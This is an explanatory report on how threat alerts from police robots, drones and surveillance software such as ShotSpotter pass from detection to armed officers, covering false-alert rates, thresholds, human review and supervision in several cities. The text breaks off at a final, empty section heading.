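# Threat alerts from police robots: human oversight and responsibility for a machine's recommendation

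## What are police robots, and what is a threat alert?

A police robot is a machine used by police that senses its surroundings, processes what it senses and acts in the physical world. The term covers remotely driven bomb-squad robots, four-legged robots, wheeled patrol robots and drones that fly to emergency calls. Some now carry software that picks out people, objects or events that may be dangerous and sends a human a message about them, called a threat alert. The human is then supposed to decide what happens next.

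Observer's *Why Robots Observe, But Humans Still Decide* (2026) describes this division of labour as a principle that developers and operators from Dubai to New York have reached independently. It is less clear how much the person decides once software has labelled somebody a threat, or who should be responsible if the label is wrong. Both questions arise even when the robot is unarmed. *Police Robots Are Not a Selfie Opportunity* (Guariglia, 2021), an article for the US digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, points out that calling the police on someone can be as deadly as an armed drone.

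### What counts as a robot

Lawyers and engineers know the definition above as the "sense-think-act" test. In *Regulating Police Robots*, Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari (2023) take it from the robotics law scholar Ryan Calo because it is broad enough to cover both a remotely flown drone and a ground patrol robot. They admit that the definition is contested. Some legal scholars think no good legal definition of a robot exists, since people, algorithms, computers and ordinary machines overlap too much.

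Part of the dispute is about autonomy. The International Organization for Standardization requires a robot to have some autonomy. Lintvedt and Sandvik explain in *Robots* (2025) that the organization means the machine can do its job based on its current state and what it senses, "without human intervention". A strict reading excludes a bomb-disposal machine whose operator steers every movement, which would be odd because such machines are one of the oldest kinds of police robot.

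Writers also disagree about whether a robot needs a body. Joh (2016), in *Policing Police Robots*, notes that the sense-think-act test could describe a program that shops online, and limits police robots to those that perform a task human officers have traditionally performed. Moe and Andrews (2026), in *Make Room for Robots*, require a physical body but still find the label very broad. They compare it to a single "vehicle policy" that would have to cover forklifts, bikes and 18-wheelers.

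For studying alerts, the most useful definition of a robot requires a physical body but no minimum level of autonomy. It includes remotely driven machines and drones, but not a program that runs on a server and moves nothing. *Police Robots*, a model set of rules from the Policing Project at New York University School of Law, also counts drones as robots.

### The main kinds

Bomb-disposal robots came first. The British Army created one in 1972 to detonate suspected car bombs in Northern Ireland, according to Undark (2023). *A $100,000 Robot Dog Is Becoming Standard in Policing* (Kelly, 2025) reports that police bomb squads have relied on ground robots since the 1980s. These robots move on wheels or tracks, and an operator usually drives them from a distance.

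Four-legged robots can climb stairs and open doors, so they can go where wheeled and tracked robots struggle. The best known is Spot, a 75-pound machine from the US company Boston Dynamics. According to the company, more than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams (police units for armed standoffs and similar emergencies) in the United States and Canada were using it by late 2025.

Wheeled patrol robots travel at walking pace around car parks, campuses and stations, filming as they go. Knightscope's *The Autonomous Security Force* describes the company's K5 robot, which combines all-round video with thermal imaging and software that detects people and number plates. Many patrol robots are used by property owners rather than police, and customers have often stopped using them. 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting* (2026) reports at least 21 deployments of security robots since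 2015, at least 13 of which had ended.

Drones are spreading much faster. In a "drone as first responder" programme, a drone flies to the scene of an emergency call and streams video to officers still on their way. By February 2026, more than 1,000 US public safety agencies, including fire departments, had obtained the federal waivers they need to automate such flights, according to *Hundreds of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across the Country* (Lipton, 2026). A waiver only gives permission, so the number of working programmes may be much smaller.

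### How much the machine does without a person

Isaacs and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which a robot can pursue a goal without human intervention, and treat it as a range. At one end, an operator drives the robot remotely. The robot may help a little, for instance by stopping short of an obstacle or gripping an object once the operator has brought the arm close. Further along, the operator sends the robot to a location, watches its progress, and overrides it or sets a new objective when that seems necessary. At the far end, the operator gives the robot only a general goal, and some robots then patrol unsupervised.

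A robot's place on this range can change. Isaacs and colleagues note that the same machine might run under remote control on one occasion and patrol alone on another. A robot can also be at several points on the range at once, because moving, detecting and using force are separate tasks. For example, a wheeled robot might patrol a car park at night and report a man with a gun. It follows its route, scans the video and flags the man without human involvement. But it carries no weapon, so any force will come from police officers, and the robot has no autonomy in that task.

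Other machines divide the tasks between software and people differently, so calling one "autonomous" without naming the task tells a reader very little. In many drone programmes, software flies the drone and a person is there "to manage the feed", as Lipton says in Truthout's *First Came the Flock Cameras. Now Local Cops Want Autonomous Drones*. In Atlanta, a private security firm's four-legged robot patrols car parks while a remote employee talks through its speaker, according to IBTimes UK's *New Robotic Security 'Dog' Patrols Atlanta*. The robot that Dallas police used to kill a gunman in 2016, a rare case of force by such a machine, was operated by remote control.

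Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divide the work of any automated system into four functions, each of which designers can automate to a different extent: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. In the car park, the machine acquires and analyses the information, while people select the response and carry it out. The slogan that robots observe and humans decide leaves out the analysis. If a camera records a man with something dark in his hand, classifying the object as a gun is an interpretation, and it may be mistaken.

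### Alert, recommendation, decision, action

Suppose the software gives the object in the man's hand a confidence score for "gun". If the score is above a set level, called the alert threshold, the system sends a message such as "possible firearm, north side of the car park", with a still image attached. This message is an alert, a claim that something dangerous may be there.

A recommendation suggests how somebody should respond. The suggestion may be explicit, as when the message ends with "send armed officers", or implied by the screen's design, such as through a red banner, a top-priority code, or a dispatch button beside the picture. An alert that mentions no response can therefore still work as a recommendation, even if the vendor insists that its product "only provides information".

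The decision is the choice a person then makes. A police dispatcher might send armed officers, send one car to take a look, or ask for a better picture first. The action is what follows in the car park, where officers arrive, perhaps with guns drawn, and order the man to the ground. This is the stage at which he could be hurt. But what the officers expect to find depends partly on the wording of a message that software wrote minutes earlier.

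Joh separates data tools, which police use to guide human decisions, from robots, which can act physically on their analysis. A patrol robot that only sends alerts belongs with the data tools under this distinction, since its body mostly serves to carry a camera.

A machine in the chain does not always make things more dangerous. Isaacs and colleagues recount a case from Chula Vista, California, in which police sent a drone after a report that a man was waving a gun. The drone's operator saw on the video that the "gun" was a lighter and told the responding officers that the man was unarmed. In the car-park example, the machine makes the report and a person has to correct any mistake in it, which is a different and possibly harder job than using a drone to correct a mistaken report.

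### In the loop and on the loop

With a human *in* the loop, nothing happens until a person approves it. The alert about the man waits until a reviewer, the person who checks alerts, has looked at the picture and confirmed it. If the reviewer has stepped out of the room, no officers come. With a human *on* the loop, the process runs unless a person stops it. The alert goes to the police after, say, twenty seconds unless the reviewer cancels it, so officers come even if the reviewer has stepped out. An inattentive reviewer will tend to delay alerts about real threats in the first arrangement and let false alerts through in the second.

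Both terms are common in the debate about military weapons. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites a 2012 Human Rights Watch report that used "human in the loop" for robots that can select targets but deliver force only on a human command. The car-park robot sends a message to a dispatcher instead of firing a weapon, and any use of force still depends on other people. This is a real safeguard if those people check the claim again, but a weak one if each of them assumes that somebody else already has.

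The phrase "human in the loop" is also unclear unless one specifies which loop. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to the ethics of military AI, criticises the many people who use the phrase without doing so. Knightscope, for example, advertises human verification of every event that its automated layer escalates, but also software that closes routine events before they reach a human. The company says that 90 per cent of events are not meaningful. A reviewer in such a system is in the loop only for the events that the software escalates, so if it mistook a real gun for an umbrella and closed the event, nobody would look at the picture.

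Joh also questions whether a human in the loop means much if the person in charge cannot understand how the machine reached its conclusion. Joh had in mind robots that decide when to use force. The objection is stronger for alerts about "aggressive behaviour", which developers in South Korea have designed patrol robots to detect, than for a still image of a supposed gun. A reviewer can look at the object in the image without understanding the software, but a reviewer who sees a man waving his arms may not know what set off the alert.

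### Five meanings of "responsible"

Suppose the object was a phone and the officers injured the man. People will ask who was responsible, and they may mean any of five things.

People who ask who was responsible for the injury may want to know what caused it. The software's error, the reviewer's approval, the dispatcher's choice and the officer's use of force were all causes. A machine can be responsible in this limited sense, just as worn brakes can be responsible for a crash. They may instead be asking whose duty it was to prevent the mistake. The reviewer was responsible for checking the picture even before anything went wrong.

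A person normally deserves blame only if they knew, or should have known, what was at stake and could have acted differently. A reviewer who had three seconds and a blurred image may have failed in the duty to check and still deserve little blame. Responsibility can also mean having to explain what happened, as a police chief may have to do before a city council without having done anything wrong. Finally, liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or undergo punishment. Under some liability rules, an employer must pay for an employee's mistake even if the employer made none.

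People who write about police robots often address only one or two of these. Governing's *The Rising Call for Regulating Police Robots* reports that the Policing Project recommends having a human oversee a robot's interactions and be accountable for them. That creates a duty and an obligation to explain, but it does not settle who deserves blame or who pays. Knightscope offers its customers "one accountable entity" and names a supervisor in the record of an incident. An investigator will then know whom to ask, but the name does not show whether the supervisor had the time and information to stop a mistake.

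### Why fixed cameras count as evidence

Much of what researchers and reporters have learned about threat alerts comes from fixed equipment: cameras with weapon-detection software, microphones that detect gunshots, and face recognition. This equipment fails the sense-think-act test defined above because it does not act physically, but it is still relevant. Moe and Andrews observe that automated security systems in buildings sense, decide and act in some of the same ways as robots with bodies. Asia Pacific Security Magazine goes further and places police software and police machines on one continuum, with one axis from hardware to software and another from dependence on an operator to autonomy.

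Commercial products already combine fixed cameras with patrol robots. Knightscope sells a retrofit that connects a customer's existing cameras to the same platform as its robots, and the same human analysts support both. An analyst who receives a still image and the label "firearm" has much the same task whether the camera is fixed or on a robot, and so does the dispatcher who hears from the analyst. Findings about how people check, pass on and act on alerts from fixed cameras should therefore apply fairly well to alerts from robots.

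Findings about accuracy apply less well to robots. A moving camera's angle, distance and lighting keep changing, so software that performs well with a camera fixed at one doorway may do worse on patrol. Unlike a fixed camera, a robot can also drive closer for a second look or let a remote operator speak to the man before anyone sends armed officers. Findings about gunshot sensors apply least well, because the reviewer has only a sound to judge, not a picture of a person or a weapon.

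## How does an alert get from the robot to an armed officer?

An alert about the man in the car park may pass through eight stages before a police officer meets him: the robot's sensor, a detection model, a confidence score, an alert threshold, a reviewer at the vendor, a monitor at the site or the police force, a dispatcher and the officer. Some systems leave stages out. *Human-in-the-Loop Robotics Demonstrates the Power of Partnership*, a marketing page from the security robot maker Cobalt, describes a system in which the robot flags an anomaly and a trained operator works out whether it is an intruder or an employee working late before anyone calls the police. In a longer chain, different people choose the settings at each stage, and most stages discard information that people at later stages could have used.

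### From the camera to the alert

The robot's manufacturer chooses the camera and how high it sits, and the customer usually chooses where and when the robot patrols. If a van or deep shadow hides the man from the camera, no later step can recover what it missed. The site owner can stop the process at this stage only by keeping the robot away or switching it off.

Some of the best public evidence on this stage comes from France. Under a 2023 law, the Paris police, the national railway SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP and the city of Cannes tested software before, during and after the 2024 Olympics that scanned surveillance video for events such as intrusions and abandoned bags. The official evaluation, the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), found that the software worked less well at night and raised fewer false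 alerts when the camera was closer. Storms forced operators to switch some cameras off temporarily, and a knock could leave a camera pointing at the wrong area. These problems would probably be worse for a moving patrol robot.

The detection model is a program trained on labelled images to recognise certain objects or behaviour. The vendor chooses the training images and the categories, and the customer may be able to switch some categories off. The model reduces several seconds of video to a label and a position, such as "firearm, right hand". Somebody watching the whole video might have noticed that the man had just taken the object from his ear. The French software sometimes placed people standing on the platform on the railway tracks, because the two overlap in a flat image. It also classified some people sitting still, particularly homeless people, as abandoned objects.

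The model attaches a confidence score to the label, say 0.87. This means an 87 per cent chance that the man has a gun only if somebody has checked that about 87 per cent of images with this score really contain guns, in places where guns are as rare as they are in the car park. The score also doesn't show what in the image led to the label. In Cannes, outstretched arms and people scratching their noses set off gun alerts, and nobody could have learned that from the score alone.

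The system then compares the score with the alert threshold. The vendor typically supplies a default, which the customer may be able to change. The system would send an alert about the man in the car park at a threshold of 0.80 but not at 0.90, in which case nobody would learn that his score was close to the threshold.

### From the alert to the officer

The vendor's reviewer is often the first human to see the alert. The vendor writes the instructions, sets the time limit for a review and designs the screen. Even small choices about the screen are contentious. In the French trials, where reviewers worked for the police and the transport operators, the screen named the type of event but did not mark what in the image had triggered the alert. RATP would have liked a marker, while SNCF preferred its staff to analyse the image without the software's influence. A marker saves time on a crowded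 image, but it may encourage automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking.

The best-documented vendor reviewers classify sounds for ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that many US cities use to detect gunfire. Its owner, SoundThinking (2026), reports that it published 200,876 alerts in 2025. The company explained in a court filing that software filters out noises that are probably fireworks or helicopters and sends the rest to human reviewers. According to a confidential operations document that the Associated Press obtained, reviewers should consider the rhythm of the sound and whether its visual pattern resembles "a sideways Christmas tree". The company aims to classify each sound in less than a minute.

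In 2021 ShotSpotter told the Associated Press that its reviewers disagreed with the software about 10 per cent of the time. The reviewers were evidently not approving everything, but the figure does not show how often they were right to disagree. The company maintains that its data prove the value of human review. Geoffrey Morrison, a scientist who studies forensic voice recognition, told the news agency that ShotSpotter should run a validation study to test whether the software and a reviewer together outperform the software alone.

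A reviewer can also issue an alert for a sound that the software classified as harmless. In a 2020 case in Chicago, the software classified a noise as a firecracker with 98 per cent confidence, and a reviewer relabelled it as a gunshot. Police and prosecutors used ShotSpotter data in charging Michael Williams with murder. He spent nearly a year in jail before a judge dismissed the case for insufficient evidence. In March 2026, SoundThinking published a statement on the city's settlement with him. An officer who receives only the word "gunshot" cannot know that the software and the reviewer disagreed.

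The alert then goes to a monitor at the site or the police force. In Pittsburgh, according to the City Controller's *Department of Public Safety ShotSpotter System* (2025), a ShotSpotter alert appears on a map in the police's Real Time Crime Center, with the recording and a note of whether the gunfire is probable or confirmed. Staff can listen again and look through nearby cameras, so they may have evidence that the vendor's reviewer lacked. A guard at the car park might recognise the man as the night cleaner. But a monitor who cancels an alert must also tell everyone who has already received it, which did not happen at Kenwood High School in Maryland after software misidentified a bag of chips as a gun.

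The dispatcher converts the alert into a type of call and a priority, using codes that the police force or the emergency call centre has chosen. This may reduce a still image, a score of 0.87 and a reviewer's hesitation to "man with a gun". The dispatcher can still question the alert, but may see no reason to if the message reads like a witness report.

The officer is the last person who can stop the process and the only one who can see the man directly. From a safe distance, the officer may be able to watch his hands and recognise the phone. But the officer has probably not seen the image behind the alert, and arrives expecting a gun. Alerts may also affect how police behave at other times. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *OIG Finds That ShotSpotter Alerts Rarely Lead to Evidence* (2021) reported that ShotSpotter had changed how some officers treated people in areas with many alerts.

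### Why most alerts about rare threats are false

Suppose a robot scans 10,000 people, one of whom has a gun. Its detector catches 95 per cent of guns and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of unarmed people. It will probably flag the armed person, but also about 10 of the 9,999 others. The precision, or share of alerts that are correct, is therefore 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 10), which is about 9 per cent.

This result depends heavily on the base rate, the share of people who are armed. If one person in 1,000 had a gun, about half of the same detector's alerts would be correct. If one in 100,000 did, fewer than 1 per cent would be correct. A vendor could truthfully quote the same error rates to customers in both settings, but those in the second would find the product nearly useless without further checks.

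Suppose we now add a reviewer who passes 95 per cent of true alerts and dismisses 90 per cent of false ones, and then a second reviewer who is equally accurate and works independently.

| After this stage | Armed people still flagged, on average | Unarmed people still flagged, on average | Share of alerts that are correct | Chance of missing the gun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.95 | 10 | 9% | 5% |
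| First reviewer | 0.90 | 1 | 47% | 10% |
| Second, independent reviewer | 0.86 | 0.1 | 90% | 14% |

Each reviewer passes 95 per cent of true alerts and 10 per cent of false ones, so each review that an alert passes multiplies the odds that it is correct by 9.5. An alert that passes two reviewers is ten times as likely to be correct as an unreviewed one. But because each reviewer also rejects one true alert in 20, using two reviewers nearly triples the chance that a gun goes unreported.

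The improvement from 47 to 90 per cent also assumes that the two reviewers are independent, meaning that if the first mistakes a phone for a gun, the second is no more likely to do the same. This is implausible when both look at the same picture. The false alerts that get past the first reviewer are mostly those in which the phone looks like a gun, and the second reviewer sees it from the same bad angle. If the second reviewer clears only 20 per cent of those false alerts instead of 90 per cent, and passes 99 per cent of the true ones, precision rises from 47 to about 53 per cent. If the second reviewer always agrees with the first, precision does not rise at all.

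The same problem affects the first reviewer. The software selects objects that resemble guns, so a reviewer's success rate on ordinary photographs is a poor guide to performance on alerts. Somebody would have to test reviewers on the false alerts the software produces.

Gathering new evidence helps more than having another person review the same image. The robot could drive round for another angle, a guard could go and look, or a monitor could check a different camera. None of these checks is fully independent of the alert, because someone told to look for a gunman may interpret what they see accordingly. But a clear view from the other side can show that a supposed gun is a phone, even if every reviewer of the first picture would have made the same mistake.

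### Setting the threshold

Raising the alert threshold also reduces false alerts, and it costs less than hiring reviewers. If a stricter setting caught 80 per cent of guns and wrongly flagged 0.01 per cent of unarmed people, about 44 per cent of alerts would be correct before human review, but the detector would miss one gun in five. A better model can reduce both kinds of error, but moving the threshold of a given model generally reduces one and increases the other.

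Engineers can measure this trade-off, but they cannot calculate how many unarmed people the police should confront for each gun found. That depends on how bad each mistake is, and the two mistakes harm different people. A missed gun endangers whoever is nearby, while a false alert takes officers away from other calls and endangers the person flagged, who had no say in how the system was set.

If missing an armed person is *k* times as bad as sending officers to an unarmed one, responding is worthwhile when the probability that the alert is correct exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + *k*). A police force that responds to every alert when only 9 per cent are correct is in effect treating missing an armed person as at least ten times as bad as responding to a false alert. Some people would accept that ratio outside a school but not in a car park where builders carry tools.

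The value of *k* also depends on the response. A question through the robot's loudspeaker does an innocent person much less harm than officers with their guns drawn. A force could therefore use a low threshold for asking someone to take another look and require much stronger evidence before sending armed officers.

In practice, contracts and workloads seem to determine much of how an alert reaches an officer. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, published in 2024, found that the city's contract with ShotSpotter set targets for avoiding missed incidents but did not measure whether alerts were confirmed as shootings. The company met its targets most of the time. A contract like this gives a vendor a reason to pass on doubtful sounds, because missed shootings count against it and false alerts do not.

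Workload, by contrast, can lead operators to raise the threshold for alerts. In Cannes, the trial team raised it after the first tests to lighten the staff's work, and staff described the change as decisive. RATP set the speed that would count as a crowd movement so high that it received no such alerts during the Olympics. This spared staff extra work but left the Comité d'évaluation with little evidence of whether the software could detect a dangerous rush.

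Police can also apply their own threshold after an alert arrives. Denver officers respond to a ShotSpotter alert only if it involves three or more shots, matches an emergency call or comes from a known hotspot, according to Denver7's *Denver leaders are deciding the future of gunshot detection technology* (2026). A matching call is fairly independent evidence. Under this rule, officers don't respond to a single shot outside a hotspot unless someone calls to report it.

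### A test with video from a patrol robot

In *Designing Multi-Robot Ground Video Sensemaking with Public Safety Professionals*, Zhou, Park and colleagues (2026) stated the trade-off they chose and tested it on video from a ground robot. They first drew up a list of 38 relevant events from 13,234 campus crime records and ten existing video collections, with help from five police officers in Virginia. The list includes shootings and holding a weapon, but also loitering, wearing a face mask and propping a door open. The researchers then drove a robot with a camera around a university campus while 22 student actors performed scripted events, and recorded 20 videos of up to half an hour each, ten by day and ten by night.

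Their software used Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose Google model, with added object tracking and detailed instructions. For each event it produced a label, a description, a reason and a confidence level of high, medium or low. The researchers split the videos into 30-second segments and compared the results with those of Gemini 2.0 without most of these additions. In the table, recall is the share of event-containing segments that the software flagged, and F1 combines precision and recall.

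| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day: researchers' system | 50.5% | 53.4% | 0.497 |
| Day: Gemini 2.0 | 76.9% | 35.1% | 0.469 |
| Night: researchers' system | 44.0% | 79.2% | 0.540 |
| Night: Gemini 2.0 | 62.3% | 36.8% | 0.438 |

The new system found many more of the events, but a larger share of its alerts were false. Zhou and colleagues intended this tradeoff because they considered a missed incident worse than extra checking. They also point to its higher F1 scores. But F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, and a police force may have good reasons to weigh them differently.

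Precision would probably be much lower on a real patrol. Nearly a third of the test segments contained a listed event, and judging by the published scores, the system also flagged roughly a third of the segments without one. If only 1 per cent of segments on an ordinary night contained an event, about 2 per cent of alerts would be correct at the same error rates. Gemini 2.0 is now an old model and current ones may do considerably better, but their precision would also fall when events are rare.

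Nine police professionals then tried the system on three investigative tasks. All felt that using it was less work than watching everything, even though it raised false alarms and missed events. Six said that the picture and explanation attached to each alert let them dismiss many false alarms at a glance, and one detective said that even a wrong alert saved time by taking him straight to the clip. Others were warier. Three wanted the system to avoid too many wrong detections, and a university police sergeant wanted someone to review alerts before they reached frontline officers.

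Six of the nine also welcomed the software's explanations, even imperfect ones. The confidence levels had a more worrying effect. One detective would check a low-confidence alert carefully but "rely more on the detection" if the level was high. This is sensible only if the levels are accurate, and the model generated them itself to rate its own output. The researchers passed them on unchanged.

The officers were looking at recorded video, with nobody waiting for a dispatch decision, and the study reports their opinions, not how many false alerts they caught. A blurred phone labelled "firearm" is harder to dismiss than an empty pavement labelled "assault". The officers also noticed that many missed events were small, brief, badly lit or near the edge of the frame, and a handgun in a car park at night could be all four.

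### How often alerts are right in the field

In the French results, precision varied widely by type of event. During the Olympics, 78 per cent of RATP's alerts about abandoned objects were false, compared with about 20 per cent for intrusions and 12 per cent for dense crowds. SNCF received 270 alerts about abandoned objects, of which 168 were false, mostly because the software had flagged station furniture, puddles or reflections. Another 81 were for cleaning and maintenance equipment that was really there but of no interest to security staff. Only 21 were useful. SNCF's precision was therefore 38 per cent counting all alerts that identified a real unattended object, and 8 per cent counting only the useful ones.

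Only Cannes tested gun detection. At the city's film festival, the software produced many false alerts and failed to detect some police officers' own guns, especially when they were close to the body. It did better at the Christmas market, after the city chose cameras mounted lower and the vendor adjusted the settings. There it detected soldiers' weapons, but bag straps and pushchairs still caused false alerts. Across all the Cannes trials, only one alert led officers to check in person, and they found a blunt ornamental sword. Wintics, the main vendor in the other trials, did not offer gun detection because it thought its software was not good enough.

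A system can raise too many alerts for staff to review, even when each one is easy to check. The Cannes system raised 37,194 alarms of all kinds during the festival. Staff processed 25,639 of them, and none required anyone to go to the scene. Nearly a third went unprocessed, although French officials had presented the software as an aid to human decisions.

Missed threats are harder to count, because somebody has to watch the same video and note what the software failed to flag. The Comité d'évaluation found that operators rarely did this. A French Senate report later concluded that the results were too limited to justify either keeping the technology permanently or abandoning it.

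ShotSpotter has a longer record, but it is hard to tell which of its alerts were correct. In 2021 the Chicago Office of Inspector General found that police responses to alerts rarely produced evidence of a gun crime. The New York City Comptroller later found that officers had confirmed only 8 to 20 per cent of the alerts in its samples as shootings. *Detroit Is Spending Millions on Gunshot Detection Tech* (The Conversation, 2026) reports that Detroit police recovered a firearm after 13.6 per cent of 5,853 alerts between 2018 and 2022 and made an arrest after two of them. Detroit police officials, however, credit the system with hundreds of search warrants and confiscated guns in 2025.

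These percentages do not measure precision. ShotSpotter told Smart Cities Dive that the New York audit focused on the wrong metrics. The police department replied, in the New York City Comptroller's *NYPD's ShotSpotter Gunshot Detection System*, that a lack of evidence at the scene does not prove that nobody fired. The department's objection is fair, since a person can shoot into the air, pick up the casings and leave. But it also makes the company's claim of 97 per cent accuracy hard for outsiders to check. The Associated Press reports that a firm hired by the company had verified that figure. The true precision probably lies between the two sets of figures, and the audits cannot narrow it down much further.

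The Pittsburgh audit, the most recent audit of a city's system, compares ShotSpotter alerts with emergency calls from the public about gunfire. Police classified 25 per cent of ShotSpotter alerts as unfounded, wrote a report after 16 per cent and made an arrest after fewer than 1 per cent. For emergency calls, the figures were 24 per cent, 14 per cent and fewer than 1 per cent. The difficulty of confirming any report of gunfire may therefore explain the low yield of ShotSpotter alerts as much as the technology does. The City Controller called 63 per cent of alerts productive, but that figure includes every case in which officers recorded that no report was necessary.

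Alerts from a robot's camera should be easier to audit than alerts based on sound. Officers who find the person in the image can usually establish whether he had a gun, and reviewers can re-examine the image if somebody has kept it. A police force that stored each image, score and reviewer's verdict alongside what officers found could calculate the precision of its alerts and choose its threshold accordingly. To estimate how many threats were missed, it would also have to check a sample of the video that produced no alert.

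## How do police forces supervise their robots in practice?

In April 2026, Observer argued that security and police robots everywhere monitor, patrol and detect anomalies, while people decide how to respond. This claim holds up well for the use of force, since no robot in the best-documented deployments could arrest or attack anyone on its own. It is less accurate for smaller decisions, such as whom to reprimand, and it doesn't address whether the person in charge was paying attention.

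Supervision of a police robot can be judged by what the robot may do alone, who receives its alerts, who may act on them and what record is kept. Police forces take roughly three approaches. Some have an operator watch the robot's video the whole time it works. Others look only after an alert from software or from a bystander pressing a button. In some cases supervision is nominal, because the person officially in charge cannot see the alerts or has almost nothing to check.

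### Continuous watching: drones and robot dogs

Police usually monitor a robot continuously when they send it to a particular incident. In Dublin, Ohio, a drone can leave a rooftop dock after an emergency call and arrive within 90 seconds, according to the City of Dublin's *Public Safety Technology*. It can stay over the scene for 20 to 25 minutes, streaming video to officers, who decide what to do. Continuous monitoring let the Chula Vista drone operator mentioned earlier recognise that a reported gun was a lighter.

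Operators can watch continuously here because flights are short and somebody has already reported trouble, so they have good reason to concentrate for 20 minutes. This might be less practical if one person had to follow several automated drones at once.

Four-legged robots work similarly during armed incidents. Kelly reports that the operator of a Spot robot steers it with a tablet while following live video, which other officers can watch on larger screens. In Hyannis, Massachusetts, in 2024, a man took his mother hostage at knifepoint and fired at officers. State police used Spot to corner him, then used tear gas and caught him. In St. Petersburg, Florida, in 2022, a man crashed a car while trying to kidnap his son, and police sent a Spot towards him, partly to see whether he was armed.

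British evidence is more limited. The Observer reports that Nottinghamshire police are testing a robot dog for sieges and hostage situations, in which it would enter first and officers would make all decisions about force. The article describes no real incident, so it is unclear how the operator and commander would share the work under pressure.

These drones and robot dogs fit the slogan "robots observe, humans decide" better than any other police robots. But they are weak evidence about threat alerts, because in these accounts a person, not software, looks for the danger. In Hyannis, for example, the officers could tell without software that the man was a threat.

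*Situational Awareness Cameras* (2023), a public policy of the New York City Police Department (NYPD), allowed only the Chief of Department to authorise the use of Digidog, the department's name for Spot. It also stated that police did not record or keep Digidog's video. Even if an operator watched an entire deployment, nobody could later check whether the operator had described the scene correctly.

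According to the New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI’s Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD (OIG-NYPD) Issues Report* (2024), an internal NYPD guide banned Digidog from routine patrol and from carrying weapons, but did not mention the Chief of Department's approval. The NYPD also had no robot-specific written safeguards against misuse. Digidog had been used in the city only five times by then, once for the fire department, so a senior officer could plausibly have considered each use. In February 2026, after a change in city law, the NYPD issued a separate policy, *Remote Controlled Robots* (2026), for Digidog and similar machines.

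### The same patrol robot in three cities

A patrol robot spends most of its time in places where nothing is happening. Watching its video around the clock would take more than four full-time staff, which would remove much of the reason to lease a robot instead of hiring a guard. Police therefore rely on automatic alerts, emergency buttons or recordings. Three cities that used Knightscope's K5 robot had very different results, and none published a full account of how people handled its alerts.

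In 2019, a K5 robot marked "POLICE" was patrolling a park in Huntington Park, near Los Angeles, when a fight broke out in the car park. Cogo Guebara ran to the robot and repeatedly pressed its emergency button. The robot told her to step out of the way and later continued on its route. NBC News' *A RoboCop, a park and a fight* (2019) reports that the button called Knightscope, the robot's maker, because the police had not yet connected it to their dispatch centre. Guebara's companion dialled 911 instead, and an ambulance crew later took away a woman with a bleeding head. It is unclear whether anyone at Knightscope heard the call.

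Only Knightscope could see the robot's live video. The police chief, Cosme Lozano, told NBC News that his officers had needed to ask the company for footage only when somebody vandalised the robot. *What the Watchbot Sees*, a summary of contracts, emails and a company slideshow that the website OneZero obtained, describes a K5 that compares faces and number plates with police databases and alerts officers to matches. But NBC News found that in practice the robot was little more than a moving security camera, so a sales document is poor evidence of what police actually receive or check.

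Lozano said the park had no signs explaining the robot because the department did not want to advertise features that did not work yet. Stacey Stephens, a Knightscope executive, added that public uncertainty about the robot's abilities helps to deter crime. That uncertainty may deter a thief who imagines that officers are watching, but it is dangerous for someone like Guebara, who lost time in an emergency because she assumed the robot could call the police.

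New York promised much closer supervision. In September 2023 Mayor Eric Adams announced that a K5 would patrol the Times Square subway station from midnight to 6 a.m., with a police officer beside it at all times. Popular Science's *NYPD retires big, egg-shaped subway surveillance robot* reports that the officer was there partly to prevent vandalism. A security officer, Kelvin Caines, told *The New York Times* that police never let the robot do anything and that he rarely saw it away from its charger. One officer could both guard a robot and check its alerts, but these are different jobs.

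The K5 pilot ended in February 2024. When the New York City Department of Investigation asked for its results, the police provided only a deployment plan, dated two weeks after the pilot began. Inspectors therefore could not determine whether police had followed their own policy. They found that the policy required a supervisor to approve each request for this type of camera, but the K5 patrolled every night on a single approval from the Chief of Transit.

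Dublin, the Ohio city that sends drones to emergency calls, also leased a K5. Vugrincic (2026), in *DubBot robot 'retires' from Dublin police after less than a year*, reports that it patrolled a parking garage from 25 July 2025 to 12 May 2026. It identified no criminal incidents, issued no tickets and helped with no arrests. A city spokesperson said the robot did not fully meet Dublin's operational needs. A second robot, meant for a park, never went into service. The pilot cost the city $67,548 after an expected refund for the second robot.

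This result could mean that the garage was quiet, that the robot deterred offenders, that its software missed incidents, or that a reviewer dismissed every alert. No public record shows how many alerts the robot sent or who checked them, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right. The City of Dublin has also added entrance gates and mirrors to the garage since the pilot began, which makes it harder to tell whether the robot itself deterred anyone.

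Dublin's emergency button could connect people with dispatchers, according to Fox News' *Cyber expert says 'Robo-Cops' are a reality that 'could' happen*.

| | Huntington Park | New York | Dublin |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the K5 did alone | Followed a set route and played messages | Followed a set route, with an officer beside it | Patrolled a garage |
| Who received its alerts | Knightscope received calls from the button | Police received heat warnings; the button reached a live representative | The button could reach dispatchers; no public record shows who received other alerts |
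| Who could act | Police, if somebody told them | The accompanying officer | Dublin police |
| What record remained | Data kept for two weeks, according to the contract documents | Video kept for 30 days | No public log of alerts |

NYPD policy allowed the New York robot to warn staff automatically about dangerously high temperatures, but not to use face recognition or software that analyses video for suspicious people or events. This K5, the most closely accompanied, was therefore not designed to raise the alerts that would most need checking. In Huntington Park, supervision was nominal because the police could not see the live video or receive the emergency calls.

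Dublin's number-plate cameras are a clearer example of officers watching only after an alert. The City of Dublin describes the cameras as "not live-monitored", but they send officers real-time alerts about stolen cars, missing people and vehicles linked to arrest warrants. The city audits use of the system every month and credits it with more than 130 investigative successes since summer 2024. It gives no count of false alerts, so the figure does not show how often officers stopped the wrong car or caught a mistake before making a stop.

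### Cancelled contracts and the return of guards

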